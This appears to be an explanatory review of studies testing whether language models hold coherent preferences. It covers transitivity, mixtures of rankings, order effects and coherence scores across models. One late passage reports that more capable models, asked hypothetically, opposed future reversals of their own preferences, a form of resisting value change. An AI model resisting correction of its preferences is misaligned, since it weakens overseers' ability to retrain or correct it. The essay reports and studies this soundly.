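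Suppose a model values an investment at r − (ρ/2)s², where r is the expected return, s the standard deviation and ρ its aversion to risk. Option A is worth 0.05 − 0.005ρ and option B is worth 0.12 − 0.02ρ, so they are equal when ρ is about 4.7. A model with a ρ of 3 should choose B, and one with a ρ of 6 should choose A. The same ρ predicts what the model will choose from any other set of investments. If those predictions are accurate, that is evidence for a utility function.

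Buchanan and Foster prove that the formula for turning scores into probabilities is a random utility model, because adding independent noise of a particular shape to each score and picking the highest total gives the same probabilities. This result holds for any model, including one that usually writes "A" whatever the options are, so it isn't evidence of a stable preference. A stable preference also requires the scores to fit together across different questions, which Buchanan and Foster tested separately.

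The models did almost perfectly on some of these tests, ranking investments transitively and rejecting any that were clearly worse than another. All 12 were risk-averse, though to different degrees.

The models were less consistent when an irrelevant feature of the menu changed. Moving an investment to another position could change the value a model seemed to place on it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model favoured one of them over the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, and that changes in strength affect which option the model chooses only when the options are close.

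### A test of one noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues argue that a single ranking is the wrong way to represent a language model's preferences. They tested seven language models on four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities was larger and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. For each set, the researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders.

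The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which a model with a single ranking satisfies if the noise is equally large in every comparison. Suppose a model ranks tea first, coffee second and cocoa last 70 per cent of the time, and cocoa first, tea second and coffee last the rest of the time.

| Comparison | How often the model chooses the first drink |
|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | 100% |
| Coffee over cocoa | 70% |
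| Tea over cocoa | 70% |

A single ranking with equal noise can't produce these figures. If tea is far enough above coffee to win every time, and cocoa ranks below coffee, then tea should always beat cocoa too, but it does so only 70 per cent of the time.

Chawla and colleagues averaged the shortfall over all sets of three items, counting sets with no shortfall as zero. Even a model with a single ranking will show some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning never falls as its lead in average win rate grows. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared them with the real answers.

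The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers also ran the test separately for each wording and order, and the excess remained significant, so pooling different versions of the question can't explain it.

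The excess was often small. Its typical size ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. For GPT-OSS 20B, it was about 1.2 points on jokes and 2.6 on the moral dilemmas. With enough answers, a test can detect departures from a single ranking even when they hardly matter for predicting choices.

The test also doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The first beats the second 92 per cent of the time, the second beats the third 57 per cent, and the first beats the third only 69 per cent. The shortfall between 92 and 69 is 23 points, although there is just one ranking. Unequal noise can't produce a majority cycle like the one with the athlete,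 but the average shortfall doesn't distinguish such cycles from milder violations.

Labels are another possible cause. Chawla and colleagues labelled the options with random letters to avoid bias towards "A". They describe drawing two letters for each pair of items and keeping them for all of that pair's comparisons. If a model favours some letters, one item in each pair would have a lasting advantage that changing the order or wording wouldn't remove. The researchers suggest how to check for this but concentrated on wording and order.

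### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. Each time the model compares items i and j, it uses ranking k with probability π_k. Within that ranking, its chance of choosing i is

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × v_ik/(v_ik + v_jk)

The first part is a coin toss, which happens with probability α_k and covers cases where a model reports picking at random. The second part is Bradley and Terry's formula, where v_ik is the strength of item i in ranking k.

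The effective number of rankings was calculated from the weights π_k. Two rankings count as 2 if their weights are equal, and as about 1.4 if their weights are 90 and 10 per cent.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
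| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

A single ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases, and nearly enough in a ninth. Values close to five are less certain, because in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

Adding rankings to a mixture never worsens its best fit to the same data, so the researchers also tested the mixtures on pairs they had left out of the fitting. In most cases the mixture predicted these at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The five or so rankings fitted to OLMo's answers about cities are therefore weak evidence that it has five rankings.

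The exceptions also create a problem for explaining the results by a mixture of rankings. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas, yet its answers still failed the test of a single ranking with equal noise by about 3.3 points. A mixture can't explain that failure, so it must have another cause, such as unequal noise or a tendency to compare different features in different pairs. The same cause could also affect the models that seemed to need several rankings.

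### Comparison with people and with factual questions

The moral dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, so Chawla and colleagues could fit the same mixture to human answers, and they found three rankings. The largest, with a weight of 59 per cent, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favoured doctors, executives and people crossing legally. Gemma 4's ranking resembled the largest human one, with a correlation of 0.68, and was unrelated to the third.

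The human answers came from many people, each of whom may have had one fixed ranking, so the mixture in those answers could come entirely from differences between people. The model's answers, however, all come from one set of weights. To compare a model with a person, researchers would need many repeated answers from the same person, as in the experiments with Tversky's gambles.

The factual questions are another reason to be cautious about calling the rankings values. Denver is the 19th largest US city. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put it 41st, while two others, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, put it third. Having several rankings of city size doesn't show that the model has several values. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and use "value pluralism" only for moral and aesthetic questions. But the fitting method treats both kinds of question alike, so it can't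 distinguish confusion from pluralism.

### Why a better fit doesn't reveal a mechanism

Chawla and colleagues call a language model a "parliament of thoughts" whose answers combine several perspectives, perhaps because it learned from text written by many people with conflicting values. They say only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism. They acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same pattern, and that nobody has yet checked the fitted rankings against a model's reasoning or internal activity.

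The data also have a deeper limit, because the fitting uses only how often each item beat each other item. When a model's majority choices form a cycle, the same counts can come from a model that draws a coherent ranking for each answer, like the adviser who always chose the shorter walk, or from one that has a fixed chance of each choice and no ranking at all.

The idea of drawing a ranking is also hard to take literally for a model that answers without reasoning first. Its scores for the possible answers are a fixed function of the question, and the only random step is drawing a token, so nothing random happens earlier that could select a ranking. A model that reasons first is different because it draws every token of its reasoning at random. It might start by considering the two people's ages in one answer and whether they were crossing legally in another, and then choose accordingly.

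A researcher could test this by asking about several pairs in the same response. If the model picks one ranking and uses it throughout the response, its answers should be correlated. For instance, after protecting a child over an executive, it should be more likely than usual to protect a pregnant woman over a doctor. The answers could also be correlated because the model makes later answers consistent with earlier ones, so the researcher would need to account for this, for example by comparing many responses in which the pairs come in different orders.

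### Improving one option at a time

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question whether a good fit to a fixed set of outcomes reveals much about a model's values. Suppose a model prefers a flat in New York to a horse, and a better flat to the first one. It should then prefer the better flat to the horse. If it prefers the horse to the better flat, its preferences form a cycle.

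They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had another model write three better and three worse versions of each. After checks, 100 of these seven-step ladders remained. They then compared every step with 30 other outcomes, ten times in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each version in one ladder over one other outcome. Their main score is the share of curves that never fall as the versions improve.

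| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent, and that coherence doesn't simply increase with capability. GPT-5.4 mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning.

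The score is demanding because it counts as a failure if even one of six improvements to an option makes the model less likely to choose it. If these dips were independent, a score of 58.6 per cent would mean that only about 8.5 per cent of improvements caused one (0.915⁶ = 0.586). For Mini with reasoning, the figure would be about 5 per cent. Judged by these rates, the models' choices seem fairly coherent.

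Noise may not explain the dips, though. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the ten answers in each order should be almost identical. A dip would then usually mean that, in at least one order, the model switched to the other outcome after the one it had been choosing improved. More repetitions wouldn't remove that switch.

A high score isn't enough to establish a preference either. A model that always answers "A" chooses each version exactly half the time when the researchers average over both orders. Its curves are flat, and because they never fall, it scores 100 per cent. The researchers also measure the overall trend to distinguish flat curves from rising ones.

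### Changes of order and wording

Changing the order of the options often changes a model's answer. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chooses between a car and $3,000 and picks whichever option is labeled "A". It takes the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, whatever the order. The researchers interpret the answers at $3,000 as indifference, since the model has to write one letter or the other. Averaging over both orders also makes their utility functions predict choices much better.

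A simpler explanation is that the model gives a small bonus to whichever option is labelled "A". If the bonus is larger than the difference in utility between the options, the model always picks A. Otherwise, it picks the option with the higher utility. This predicts the same answers without assuming that the model is signalling indifference.

The pattern may also reflect a gap in the model's preferences. If the model were indifferent between the car and $3,000, an extra dollar should settle the choice. If it picked "A" at every amount from $2,500 to $3,500, it would look more like Sartre's student, whom a small bonus doesn't sway. We can't distinguish these two cases with only three widely spaced amounts.

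Superficial changes to the question seem to matter less. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. The utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all these versions. Changing the temperature hardly affected the mean utilities, which had correlations above 0.99.

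They also placed the questions after increasing amounts of text about an unrelated programming problem. Over ten stages, GPT-4o mini's utilities for seven outcomes barely changed. This resembles asking later in a conversation about something unrelated. A harder test would use earlier text that is relevant to the choice. For example, a researcher could tell the model that it had chosen the option it rejected and ask it to explain why, as in the choice blindness experiments.

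### Reasoning, training and new versions

Letting a model reason before answering can change its choices substantially. GPT-5.4 Nano's score on the ladders more than doubled when it reasoned first. The preferences a model shows in a single token, which Buchanan and Foster measured, may therefore differ from those it shows after reasoning. The higher score could mean that reasoning uncovers a ranking the model already had, or that it constructs a more orderly answer each time. In the second case, two rounds of reasoning about the same pair could still end in different choices.

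Different models often share preferences. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two models' rankings of question types typically correlated at about 0.79, and their rankings of industries at 0.5 to 0.6. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. But the moral rankings of the two Gemma models, which come from the same developer, correlated at only 0.06. Gemma 4 was both newer and larger than Gemma 3, so we can't tell which difference explains the low correlation.

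Preferences may also change between versions because the model's beliefs changed, not its values. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that already believes cancer has been cured may place little value on learning that it has been. A newer model with more recent information could therefore rank outcomes differently even if its values were the same.

Less is known about how preferences develop during training. Wang and colleagues could not test models from before the final stages of training, so they can't say when the dislike of tedious tasks appears. Later training can change preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched that level.

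Omohundro's argument implies that an agent with a utility function will usually resist changes to its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of this resistance by asking models to compare outcomes, including some in which the model's own preference between two things would reverse in the future. More capable models were more opposed to these reversals. But the questions were hypothetical, and a model may express opposition to a change without doing anything to prevent it.

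### How much coherence a preference needs

Much of the disagreement comes from using different standards. For the model that ranks tea first 70 per cent of the time and cocoa first otherwise, the single ranking of tea, coffee, cocoa correctly predicts the more common choice in all three pairs. That ranking would score 100 per cent on Mazeika and colleagues' measure, but it fails Chawla and colleagues' test by 30 percentage points. GPT-4o's score of 92 per cent therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that one ranking with equal noise is wrong.

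Some of the disagreement is factual. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that coherence rises with capability, while Ajayi and colleagues found that it does not. The first two studies compared 20 or more models of very different ability, while the third reports its result for three sizes of one recent model. Coherence might rise steeply from weak models to strong ones and then level off. Running the ladder test on the older models would help settle this.

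There is also a fact about whether a model keeps to one of several rankings throughout a response, but overall choice percentages can't show it.

Whether choices are coherent enough to count as preferences depends on how we define preferences, and people don't meet the strictest standards either. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked participants the same question three times in a row, most did not give the same answer every time. Wang and colleagues had no human participants, so their results can't show whether models choose tasks more or less coherently than people do.

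The right standard depends on what someone wants to predict. A company that uses a model for thousands of similar choices may only need to know the model's most common answer and how often it gives a different one. Chawla and colleagues point out that a person who asks once gets only one sample of the model's answers. If she asks the model to choose between tea and cocoa, she has a 30 per cent chance of getting cocoa, no matter how stable the overall percentages are.
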